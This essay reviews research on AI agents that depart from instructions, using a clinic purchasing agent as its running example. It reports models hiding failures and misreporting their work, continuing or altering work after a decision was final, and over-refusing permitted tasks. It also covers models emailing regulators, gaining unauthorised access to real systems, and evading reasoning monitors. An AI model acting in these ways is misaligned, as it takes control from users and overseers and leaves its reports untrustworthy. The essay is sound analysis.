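Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted reasons in models' reasoning. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which normally include Einstein more than 99% of the time. They started the model's reasoning with a sentence about leaving him out. Some planted reasons were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups having co-opted his name, and others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. The expected name then appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the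 kind of reason.

When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models often gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a variety of fields. Depending on the model, they disclosed the plausible reasons 14% to 71% of the time and the extreme ones 1% to 18%. The planted motives were artificial, and the researchers counted disclosures strictly, so the true rates may be higher. Still, the models were least open about the reasons a user would most want to know. An agent that paid the technician to close an alarm and raise its performance score might similarly give the vaccines as its reason.

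Other researchers think that such tests make displayed reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step narrative, so reasoning that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that nobody should take the text at face value. But its experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information to monitor models in practice. METR compares the text to a scratchpad that a model works on, rather than a story the model tells about itself.

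Whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely did so when using the hint took some computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

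For the $620 repair, this suggests that the written reasoning would probably include the steps the AI had to work through, such as comparing the cost of a technician with the value of the vaccines. It could easily omit a tendency to close alarms, because the AI can act on that tendency without reasoning about it.

Even complete reasoning is hard to interpret. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered by having a model continue from that step 50 times and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model checked for mistakes looked almost identical, but one changed nothing and the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text were only partly able to identify the important steps, and even specially trained judges did poorly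 when the answer was correct. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a study of nine models, found that models often keep writing out reasoning after they have internally settled on an answer.

A careful reader can sometimes catch a mismatch between an AI's stated reasoning and its decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined the errors of a poker-playing agent that stated its estimates and its rule before each decision. In a third of the errors, the decision did not follow from what the agent had just stated. In one case, by its own estimates and rule, it should have raised, but it did not because its hand had "marginal strength".

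Sometimes the user has no explanation to read. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), agents faced a conflict between instructions in their memory and a written procedure. In 89.0% of 1,383 runs they disclosed nothing about the conflict, and in 5.9% they stopped to ask. When they resolved the conflict by using a tool, they almost never wrote any accompanying text. If a user later asked such an agent to explain itself, it would have to compose the explanation from scratch.

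Displayed reasoning is therefore better at exposing a loose agent than at clearing a careful one. If the manager reads that the agent made a payment to improve its score, she has strong evidence that it is loose. But if the reasoning exposes only half of a loose agent's unwarranted violations and looks clean for the other half, clean reasoning would raise her belief that the agent is careful from 29% to only 42%.

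### Explanations that support wrong answers

People can trust a machine too much even when it offers no persuasive explanation. In 2016, Paul Robinette's volunteers followed a robot that had just guided them badly. Language models may add to this tendency because they can supply a fluent reason for any answer. The experiments on this effect involve wrong advice rather than broken rules, but they test the same task the manager faces, deciding whether to accept a machine's account.

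In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people rate six job applicants with help from an algorithm. Its suitability scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a chart of how grades, English skills and other features had affected each score. The charts for the wrong scores contained evidence of the error. For example, one counted English skills against an applicant whose CV described fluent English.

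The chart made little difference when the scores were accurate. When the scores were wrong, people who saw the chart stayed closer to them than people who didn't. They also felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58), though they didn't report trusting it more. Evidence of a mistake seems to help only if people compare it with something else. The manager could make the same error by glancing at a temperature log and never comparing it with the second thermometer.

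Users may be better at judging an AI's answers when it also gives arguments against them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

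| Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers as often with the full reasoning as with no explanation. This doesn't support their conclusion that displayed reasoning makes people accept wrong answers as well as correct ones. Arguments on both sides were the only kind of explanation that clearly improved both columns, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could be due to chance.

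In this experiment, participants said 83% of the time that one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They said the same of the AI's actual reasoning 56.5% of the time.

People also find it hard to notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's verdict on whether a pictured social situation was morally acceptable, along with its reasoning, which the researchers had altered in some cases. Participants reported an error 69% of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% when it contained invented details, but only 39% when an important step was missing. About 16% reported an error in sound reasoning.

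Trust in the AI closely followed agreement with its verdict, and people reported fewer errors when the wording was confident. A manager who is relieved about the vaccines is therefore a poor judge of the agent's account. Every sentence in it could be true even if it left out that the agent never read the second thermometer, and she might be less suspicious of a plausible account than an implausible one.

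### Choosing the right party

Calibrated trust is difficult to score. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, offer a formal definition for tasks that either a person or an agent can do. Let T be how well the person thinks the agent will do the task and B how well she thinks she will do it herself. Let A and H be how well the agent and the human actually do it. Her trust is appropriate in two cases:

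- T > B, A ≥ H, and she chooses the agent
- T < B, H ≥ A, and she chooses herself

A user over-trusts the agent if she believes it is better at the task and chooses it when she is in fact better. She under-trusts it if she believes she is better and does the task herself when the agent would have done it better. If she chooses the party she thinks is worse, she is inconsistent under this definition, whatever the outcome.

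The researchers tested the definition with 160 people, who estimated the calories in pictured meals over 15 rounds. In each round they saw an AI's estimate and explanation, then chose between its answer and their own. One group got a basic explanation. In the other three, the AI stressed its honesty, transparency or fairness, and the fairness version described possible biases in its data.

| Explanation | Appropriate | Over-trust | Under-trust | Inconsistent |
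|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 41.8% | 5.0% | 12.3% | 40.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 35.3% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 6.5% | 15.3% | 37.0% |
| Fairness, with possible biases | 55.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 27.8% |

Disclosing possible biases clearly increased appropriate trust, and most of the gain came from fewer inconsistent choices. The disclosures apparently didn't make people more cautious. Over-trust was slightly higher than with the basic explanation, though that could be chance. Mehrotra and colleagues note that the disclosures worked by increasing trust. One participant considered an AI that admitted to biased data more trustworthy than their own common sense.

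The honesty explanations usually began with the AI saying that it thought honesty was important, then described its uncertainty. They raised trust ratings by about 8 points out of 100 but did not make trust significantly more appropriate. A lax purchasing agent could also say that it values honesty, so the manager should give that statement no weight.

The study's definition of trustworthiness works poorly for justified violations because, for each round, it counted whoever came closer to the right answer as more trustworthy. An agent that made a sensible decision and had bad luck would not have deserved trust by this standard. A fairer test would score the agent's decision based on what it could have known at the time.

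### Making a reason checkable

The manager needs evidence that an agent that is loose with rules would have struggled to produce. She could get it in four main ways, but no experiment appears to have compared them after a justified violation.

| Check | What it could confirm | How a loose agent might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A log the agent can't edit | When it asked for approval, and when and what it paid | The log has no entry for a thermometer it should have read |
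| Evidence captured at the time | The fridge temperature and the technician's quote before payment | The agent chooses what to capture |
| Review by a third party | Whether the fridge needed repair and the price was fair | The reviewer relies on the agent's account or works for the vendor |
| A record of past exceptions | How often it breaks the limit, and how often its reasons held up | The record is short, or predates a software update |

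A log is weak evidence if the agent can write to it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on 11 language models in situations where something prevented them from doing the task properly. The agents often hid the failure by guessing results, switching to another source of information or fabricating files. A spreadsheet of fridge temperatures that the agent saved itself is therefore not much better evidence than the agent's own account. The sensor's manufacturer might keep its own copy of the readings, which the agent couldn't change.

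An agent's final report can also mislead users. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents under pressure to report success were more likely to deceive the person they reported to. One agent exaggerated how much of a coding job it had finished, but reported the same situation truthfully when there was no pressure. People who saw only the report could not have known that the work was incomplete. Access to the intermediate steps would let them check.

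Evidence from before the act has the further advantage that the agent can't have fitted it to the outcome. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) applies this idea to a game in which players try to identify hidden werewolves. Before each vote, the system records whom the agent should suspect most. If the agent votes for someone else, a reviewer can ask whether it ignored a useful clue, had better information or was acting strategically. The purchasing agent could similarly record its readings, options and estimate of the loss before it paid. The manager could then see whether the agent had considered calling the nurse, and whether the payment followed from its figures.

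Captured evidence can show that the fridge was warm, but it may not show that $620 was a reasonable price. An independent refrigeration engineer could judge that, and would be useful even if sometimes wrong. If the engineer approved every warranted repair and one unwarranted repair in ten, a favourable review would raise the manager's belief from 29% to 68%. The engineer's fee might exceed the value of the information for a single payment, so she might reserve such reviews for large payments.

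Unlike the other checks, a track record can raise the user's confidence that the agent is careful above 80%, because it shows how often the agent breaks rules when it has no good reason to. In the original illustration, ten tasks without a violation would raise her confidence from 80% to 97%. If the agent then broke a rule without explanation, she would still be 75% sure that it was careful, compared with 29% for a new agent.

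That calculation assumes that a loose agent would have broken a rule in one task out of five. Routine orders under $500 don't test whether an agent will obey the spending limit, so the record should also include times when the limit held up a purchase and the agent kept to it, such as when it left a $540 printer in the basket until she approved it.

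## When do today's AI agents depart from instructions, and how do people react?

The closest published test suggests that many language models would have kept to the clinic's $500 limit and let the vaccines spoil. In other tests, models made the opposite mistake and took drastic steps that nobody requested. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, and most of the people who reacted to it had read about the behaviour rather than experienced it.

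### One cent over the limit

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 Americans and 13 language models the same ten everyday decisions. Each decision stated a policy and described a case that broke it by one of six margins. In the decision most like the purchasing agent's, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10. When the flour cost $10.01, 92% of people bought it, but most of the models refused nearly every time.

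People were similarly flexible in other cases. For example, 73% would take back a shirt that had arrived torn, although the policy required returns to be in original condition, and 79% would approve welfare benefits for a family earning one dollar over the threshold. They grew stricter as the size of the violation increased. About 60% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, while 91% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models mostly refused whatever the distance. Across the 60 combinations of decision and violation size, people refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55 and Google's Gemini models in 48.

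GPT-4o still wouldn't buy the flour when asked to reason about consequences. Its stated reason was that "adhering to the budget respects your friend's wishes and maintains trust". The experiment can't show that this was wrong, because participants took the shopper's place, not the friend's. Someone who would spend the extra cent themselves might still want a program to stop at $10, just as some people who would have pushed the stranger off the footbridge preferred a partner who wouldn't. The test also allowed only a yes or no answer, so neither people nor models could call the friend and ask.

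DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to train two models to use better judgement. They measured the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and people's.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with their explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations from a different scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

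Training on explanations helped both GPT-4o and Gemini, even in scenarios that the training had not covered. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than Gemini, which came closer to people when it was trained on answers alone. Asking a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to reason step by step only narrowed its gap with people from 45.3 points to 40.6.

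A small gap isn't quite the same as good judgement. A model that matched people perfectly on the delivery 0.01 miles outside the area would approve it about 60% of the time. That inconsistency would baffle a customer, and the clinic's manager couldn't predict whether next month's emergency repair would go ahead. She might prefer an agent that always refused, or one that always allowed an extra 5%.

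The newest models in the study date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published the same test on their successors, so the models of late 2026 may follow instructions less rigidly. Other kinds of tests show that newer models can readily depart from instructions when the stakes are higher and they have tools to act with.

### Agents that report their users

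In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a report on its safety tests. In some tests, researchers put the model in a simulated workplace, let it discover serious wrongdoing, gave it access to a command line or an email account, and told it something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". Anthropic reported that under these conditions the model frequently locked users out of systems or emailed the media and law enforcement.

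In one test, the model was managing information for a fictional drug company when it found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. A user had asked it a simple, loosely related question, but before the user could intervene, the model emailed a summary to US drug and health regulators and copied in a news organisation. This broke confidentiality, but the model had been instructed to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with routine procedures, so it is debatable whether it broke a rule.

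Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted, a category much wider than reporting wrongdoing. It found 58 with Claude Opus 4, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. The company called reporting wrongdoing "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that it could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

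The public reacted mostly to a shorter account posted by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote that a model that caught a user doing something "egregiously immoral" would contact the press and regulators. VentureBeat collected replies from software developers and company founders. One asked why people would use such tools when models commonly mistake "recipes for spicy mayo" for something dangerous. Another objected to a built-in "rat", even for people who do nothing wrong. A third wrote, "i will never give this model access to my computer." Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour appeared only in tests with unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools, but the criticism continued.

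Fortune (2025) reported that others called the behaviour "scary" and "alarming", then argued that the company deserved credit for disclosing it and that a backlash might discourage other companies from being as open. These reactions don't show how many customers stopped using the model. The critics were a vocal group of experts, and most of them were imagining a future violation. Their complaint still resembles that of the scouts in the military game, one of the robot experiments, who lost trust in a partner that put the mission ahead of their safety. An agent that reports its user goes even further in putting someone else's interests ahead of the user's.

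In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another in simulated conversations. Anthropic used it to place models inside fictional organisations, give them routine tasks and hide signs of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report a company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspected that they were following a familiar story more than weighing the harm. All seven models tested reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and leadership's involvement in the wrongdoing also affected reporting. Anthropic judged reporting to be generally inappropriate for current systems, which often see only part of a situation and misunderstand some of what they see.

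Bias could make those mistakes affect some groups more than others. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues cite a study in which language models judged descriptions of home surveillance videos and were more likely to call the police in minority neighbourhoods.

### What newer models do

Later tests found large differences between models. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), OpenAI's GPT models took the fewest unrequested drastic actions. xAI's Grok 4 often took such actions and then described them inaccurately when questioned, which would leave its user with both a violation and a false explanation.

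*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations run on models released up to the middle of that year. In one, a model working at an AI company finds evidence that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. It raises the matter, and the leadership replies that they have looked into it and are satisfied. Thirteen models went through this simulation 20 times each, and they sent confidential information to outsiders in nine of the 260 runs. One model did so three times, six did so once and six never did. The count excludes runs in which a model persuaded or helped a human colleague to send the information. In one earlier run, Claude Opus 4.5 found its own messages to outsiders blocked, then gave a frightened junior employee the evidence and drafted a post for her.

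Comparing these figures with those from 2025 can't show a trend, because the scenarios and counting methods differ. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so their rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

Overriding people inside the organisation was much more common than reporting them to outsiders. In another simulation, each model had objected to a research project on ethical grounds, and the project's leader had told it that the decision was final. Ten of the 12 models still paused or changed the work, and told the team, in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs. Telling the team would help it, but these violations don't count as justified, because the leader already knew the model's reason and had rejected it. The equivalent at the clinic would be an agent that rang the manager about the repair, was told no, and paid for it anyway.

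The same model can also obey too much at some times and too little at others. One simulation gave models access to the laptop of a startup founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 created or changed company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. In another run, it helped send investors a misleading figure, then found stronger evidence and warned them not to rely on the figure, even though the founder had told it to stop taking actions. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules, a model should refuse in such a case. A user who saw only one of these runs would badly misjudge how the model behaves.

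Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 took risky actions on its own initiative less often than Sonnet 4.6. But in coding tasks related to cybersecurity, the newer model also refused more requests that it should have accepted. Reducing the risky behaviour may have increased these refusals, though one comparison between two models can't establish that.

### Do people want machines that report them?

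Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, compare reporting by machines with the pro-social rule breaking studied among employees. They point out that an AI agent has at least two masters, its producer and its user. They favour machines that could report their producer, for example for collecting data after a user has refused consent. The report would go first to the producer's compliance staff, and to an independent auditor or a regulator if that failed or the matter was urgent.

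Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about the user as exceptions to confidentiality, like those that let a doctor disclose something a patient said, rather than as whistleblowing. Their examples range from a smart speaker that overhears plans for a terrorist attack to a smart house that calls the police over a teenager's marijuana smoke. They would protect privacy in the home very strongly.

This distinction matters for trust because a different person loses something in each case. A user might trust an agent more for exposing its own maker. But a user whom the agent reports will almost never accept the reason, even if the user is well informed, so the act can seem justified only to other people, such as the patients in a falsified drug trial.

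The available surveys are about companies rather than agents. Verasight's *A slim majority say apps should monitor users and report crime* found that 51% of 2,000 Americans agreed with this in September 2023 and 49% disagreed. More people disagreed strongly (24%) than agreed strongly (16%). The question was about websites and apps in general. In The Logic (2026), a Canadian news outlet, 77% of subscribers surveyed supported requiring chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence. Nearly all of them also had reservations about trusting those companies with their privacy. They weren't a representative sample, and they answered soon after a mass shooting.

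That shooting, in British Columbia in February 2026, killed eight people. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker's ChatGPT account and considered telling the police, but didn't because it saw no credible, imminent plan. Canadian officials then questioned that decision. Yet when people learned that the company reported some users to the police, Futurism found people online angry about surveillance and about sending armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis. In both cases the company's staff made the decision, with more information than a model would usually have mid-task.

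Together, the surveys suggest that people accept reporting when lives are in immediate danger and are divided about it otherwise. No one appears to have asked people, in a survey or experiment, whether they would keep using an agent that had reported someone. Nor does anyone seem to have asked a representative sample how they feel about an agent overriding its user's instructions for the user's benefit, which is closer to what happened at the clinic.

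### When the agent is wrong about where it is

An agent can act for a reason that would justify the act if its beliefs about the situation were correct. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet.

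In July, the company described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated in their written reasoning. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its statements. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that favoured continuing and for pursuing the task recklessly.

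The evidence for the first fault is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took outputs the model had seen during the exercise and showed them, one at a time and without the history, to separate copies of the model. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that it was real. The model was then more likely to mention possible harm, but it behaved almost the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

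The other models went wrong in different ways. One realised that its surroundings were real and stopped, but this may have been luck, since most reruns from the same point continued. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised early that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

None of these cases is a justified violation, because the models had good evidence that their actions might harm real organisations, like a purchasing agent who could have checked a second thermometer. They also had no competing good to protect. Their only reason was to finish an exercise, and neither the people running it nor the organisations affected would have accepted that reason.

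The models have a partial excuse, since the people who set up the exercise told them something false and didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic tested whether monitoring programs that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. New monitors designed to detect sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its environment was simulated. Other safeguards, which the company uses in its released products, would have blocked it.

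In a simulated version of the same exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. The 30% is therefore hard to interpret, although a model that routinely justifies continuing by writing "this is only a test" will sometimes be right by chance.

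### Justified violations in everyday use

There appears to be no well-documented case in which a deployed agent or vehicle broke a rule for a good reason and someone then measured how much its users relied on it. For example, a driverless car might cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree. The company's records would include its passengers' later bookings, but nobody has published a comparison based on such records.

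The public record leans towards bad violations partly because good ones attract less attention. When an agent breaks a rule and saves a clinic's vaccines, the clinic has no incident to report. Lynch and colleagues describe a well-known case from real use in which a volunteer maintainer of widely used software rejected an agent's proposed change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to get him to reverse the decision. People who hear only about such cases may come to expect the worst of any agent that acts on its own judgement, including the one that saved the vaccines.

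The clearest record of lost confidence after the 2026 incidents comes from the developer, Anthropic. In a report on later models, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Calibrated trust should fall in this way after an unjustified violation, but this is a company's formal assessment of its own products and doesn't measure whether customers still depend on them.

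### From robot teammates to unseen agents

Some findings from the robot experiments should carry over to software, because they concern what a person learns from a violation rather than the machine's body. The most likely one is that it matters whose interest the act served. The scouts' partner and the robot at the dried-up river differed in this respect, and it also seems to explain why people recoil from an agent that might report them but tolerate one that reports an imminent attack. This is only a plausible reading of two kinds of data, and evidence from people whom an agent had actually let down would strengthen it.

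The size and speed of the recoveries are much less likely to transfer. In the river and fire games, the person noticed the departure at once and then watched the robot do its job for several more minutes. A purchasing agent may place hundreds of orders between the user's checks of the log. A violation can't reduce trust until someone notices it, and a user who discovers one late has to wonder whether there were others.

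Some departures from instructions are very hard to notice. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had followed its instructions, and told them that an honest "no" would be used to train future models out of ethical refusals. Five Claude models gave the false answer in between 62% and 86% of cases. Claude Mythos Preview's rate fell from 86% to 17% when the honest answer would have had the opposite effect. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so other models' lower rates don't prove that those models are more honest. Allowing the models to decline cut the false answers to 27% or less. Unlike a robot's open refusal, a false label looks the same as an honest one to whoever collects it.

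An agent's mistakes matter more when it is widely used. Suppose that one in 10,000 business users is committing serious fraud, and that an agent reports 90% of them but also one in 1,000 honest users. Among a million users, it would correctly report 90 people and wrongly report about 1,000. The clinic's $120 overspend is also a bigger concern for a vendor whose agent runs in 50,000 clinics, because the agent's idea of an emergency in effect sets a spending policy that none of those clinics agreed to.

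Robot experiments measure the trust of the person who was there, but news also spreads between users. In May 2025, people who had never seen Claude Opus 4 report anyone said they would not let it near their computers, and some of them blamed the whole company. The manager might similarly cut her agent's limit because of an overspend at a clinic she doesn't know, whether or not the overspend was justified.

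But having many copies also makes an agent easier to check than a human assistant or a single robot. Its vendor could stage the same fridge failure 1,000 times, with a working sensor in half the runs and a faulty one in the rest, and publish how often the agent paid. The vendor would have to test the version the clinic uses, under the clinic's own instructions, because a phrase as short as "act boldly" can change what a model does.

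## What should an agent do when its instructions seem wrong?

An agent that doubts an instruction has options besides obeying or disobeying it. The table lists six responses to the half-awake manager's order to cut the fridge's power and stop its alarm, starting with the one that leaves her the most control.

| Option | At the clinic | What the manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and flag | Cut the power and tell her the vaccines are inside | Order it back on while they are still cold |
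| Ask first | Ask whether she wants the power off with the vaccines inside | Decide before anything happens |
| Pause | Leave the power on for ten minutes and ring her again | Decide, if she answers in time |
| Refuse | Leave the power on and tell her why | Pull the plug herself |
| Deviate reversibly and report at once | Silence the alarm instead and tell her | Turn the alarm back on |
| Deviate irreversibly | Pay a technician $620 to fix the fridge | Change what the agent may do next time |

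The options that leave her the most control are not always the safest. Complying ruins the vaccines if she falls asleep before she reads the message. Pausing does no harm here, but pausing before an urgent repair would let the fridge warm. Silencing the alarm is reversible only if somebody knows it is off, because otherwise the fridge can fail unnoticed.

### Is it better to act or to ask?

A simple comparison shows why asking usually beats acting alone. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, B the harm it would avoid, C the cost of a mistaken deviation, L the cost of lost trust, and D the cost of delay. If obeying counts as zero, then

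value of deviating = pB − (1 − p)C − L

value of asking = pB − D

The second line omits C because the person who answers stops the agent when it is wrong, and it omits L because the agent has broken no rule. With p = 0.9, B = 10, C = 50, L = 3 and D = 1, deviating is worth 9 − 5 − 3 = 1 and asking is worth 9 − 1 = 8.

Asking is better whenever D is less than (1 − p)C + L, which is 8 here. Even an agent that is certain it is right should ask unless the harm from the delay would exceed 3, the value of the trust it would lose by acting without asking.

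The same formulas give the confidence an agent needs before it should do anything other than obey. Asking is better than obeying once p exceeds D/B, or 10%. Deviating is better than obeying only once p exceeds (C + L)/(B + C), which is 53/60, or 88%. An agent that can reach somebody should therefore raise even weak suspicions, while one that can't should obey unless it is nearly sure the instructions are wrong. If the agent can undo a mistake, so that C falls from 50 to 5, deviating is worth 5.5 and the threshold for deviating drops to 53%.

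Deviating becomes better than asking when nobody can answer in time. If waiting would destroy the whole benefit, D is 9, so asking is worth 0 and deviating is still worth 1. Often the agent doesn't know whether anyone will answer. It can then ask, wait, and deviate only if it hears nothing. If q is the chance of an answer, and the loss from waiting is no greater than before, that plan is worth 9q + (1 − q) − 1, or 8q. This is better than deviating at once if q is greater than 1/8. The purchasing agent did roughly this when it asked twice before paying the technician.

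That payment looks better in dollars than it does in these numbers, because little money was at risk. Suppose the repair would save $8,000 of vaccines for $620, and the lost trust would cost the clinic $2,000 in extra checking. If nobody has answered, paying is better than keeping to the limit when the chance that the sensor is right is above (620 + 2,000)/8,000, or about 33%. A coding agent about to delete what looks like a duplicate database is closer to the case where C is 50.

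The comparison overstates the value of asking in two ways. First, it assumes that the manager answers correctly, which she may not do when half-awake. If she wrongly turned down a third of the good proposals, asking would be worth 5, which is still better than deviating. Second, it counts delay as the only drawback of asking. Mirsky's *Bad AI, Good AI* describes an experiment in which people found a robot that interrupted them with questions significantly less helpful, even when the team did no worse. An agent that asks about every box of gloves may also teach the manager to approve requests without reading them, so that her approval no longer protects anyone.

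### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) analyse the narrower choice between obeying and refusing. Their game has a leader, such as a blind handler, and a follower, such as a guide dog. In each round, the leader proposes an action. If the follower obeys, the action happens; otherwise, both stay where they are. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

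The leader can tell which actions lead straight to the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the others are harmful. Hornig and Mirsky wrote a version for training software, with the following payoffs.

| Leader's proposal | Follower's response | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Obeys | +1 | 0 |
| Harmless, but doesn't reach the goal | Obeys | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Obeys | −1 | −1 |
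| Harmful | Disobeys | 0 | +1 |
| Anything else | Disobeys | 0 | −1 |

In a single round, the follower's best strategy is to block harmful actions and obey all others, and the leader's best strategy is to propose an action that reaches the goal, if there is one. Over several rounds, the leader may first have to try other actions and rely on the follower to block the dangerous ones.

Suppose a handler at a corner with his dog wants to reach a pharmacy. He doesn't know that the left path ends in an open trench and the right path leads to a crossing opposite the pharmacy. He says "left", and the dog refuses and earns a point. He says "right", and the dog obeys. At the crossing he says "forward", the dog obeys again, and the handler earns a point for arriving. If the dog had obeyed "left", both would have lost a point and the game would have ended in the trench.

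Suppose the path on the right leads only to a closed courtyard. Hornig and Mirsky call this a safety trap, a place where no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another such place. The dog keeps the handler safe forever but never gets him to the pharmacy. It also earns a point each time he tries the trench, so with these payoffs it scores higher in the trap than at the pharmacy.

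Hornig and Mirsky argue that if the goal is reachable from the start, optimal play reaches it in finite time, partly because the follower loses a point whenever it blocks a move that would reach the goal. They see an advantage in not having to reward the follower for success, since designers can then train it on safety alone. But the lack of that reward is also why the trap earns the follower so many points. For example, a purchasing agent that earned a point for every bad order it blocked would have no reason to help the manager write better ones.

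The follower in the game also never makes a mistake. If it could only judge an action harmful with probability p, refusing would be worth p − (1 − p) and obeying −p. It should refuse whenever p is above one third, but about two in three refusals would be needless close to that threshold. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems make errors, and they propose using the game to study how people react to disobedience. Those studies would need a penalty for needless refusals that reflects how annoying people find them.

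The players can't talk to each other, and the follower can only veto. The game supports refusing to cut the fridge's power, but it has no move for paying the technician. Hornig and Mirsky mention that an extension could let the follower choose a different action.

### Who should have the last word?

Mirsky would let machines do more than veto a command. In a staged procedure that Mirsky developed with Peter Stone, the agent starts from standing goals, such as keeping its user safe. It then works out what the user wants now, infers how the user plans to get it, and checks whether that plan conflicts with either set of goals. If it does, the agent can propose another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

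The third step lets the agent object early. A guide robot might see that the next turn is safe but that the route ends at a crossing its handler can't manage. It could then suggest another route before they set off. A purchasing agent that noticed the fridge starting to fail at four in the afternoon could have brought up the repair while the manager was still at her desk.

Mirsky also argues that an agent's disobedience should match the autonomy it already has, on a scale from zero to five. This is less useful for deciding what an agent may do, because the scale measures the machine's independence rather than the user's loss of control. In the level-one example, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. In the level-three example, a surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding. The grammar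 checker ranks lower, but overriding an explicit "no" seems more intrusive than pausing.

Mirsky would first allow disobedience in settings where human and machine share all their goals, define clearly in advance where the machine may act alone, and leave its designers in ultimate control, including over the threshold for intervening. Attackers might also exploit the ability to disobey by persuading a machine to ignore its own safeguards. At the clinic, a fraudster could fake a fridge alarm and send the agent an invoice for the repair.

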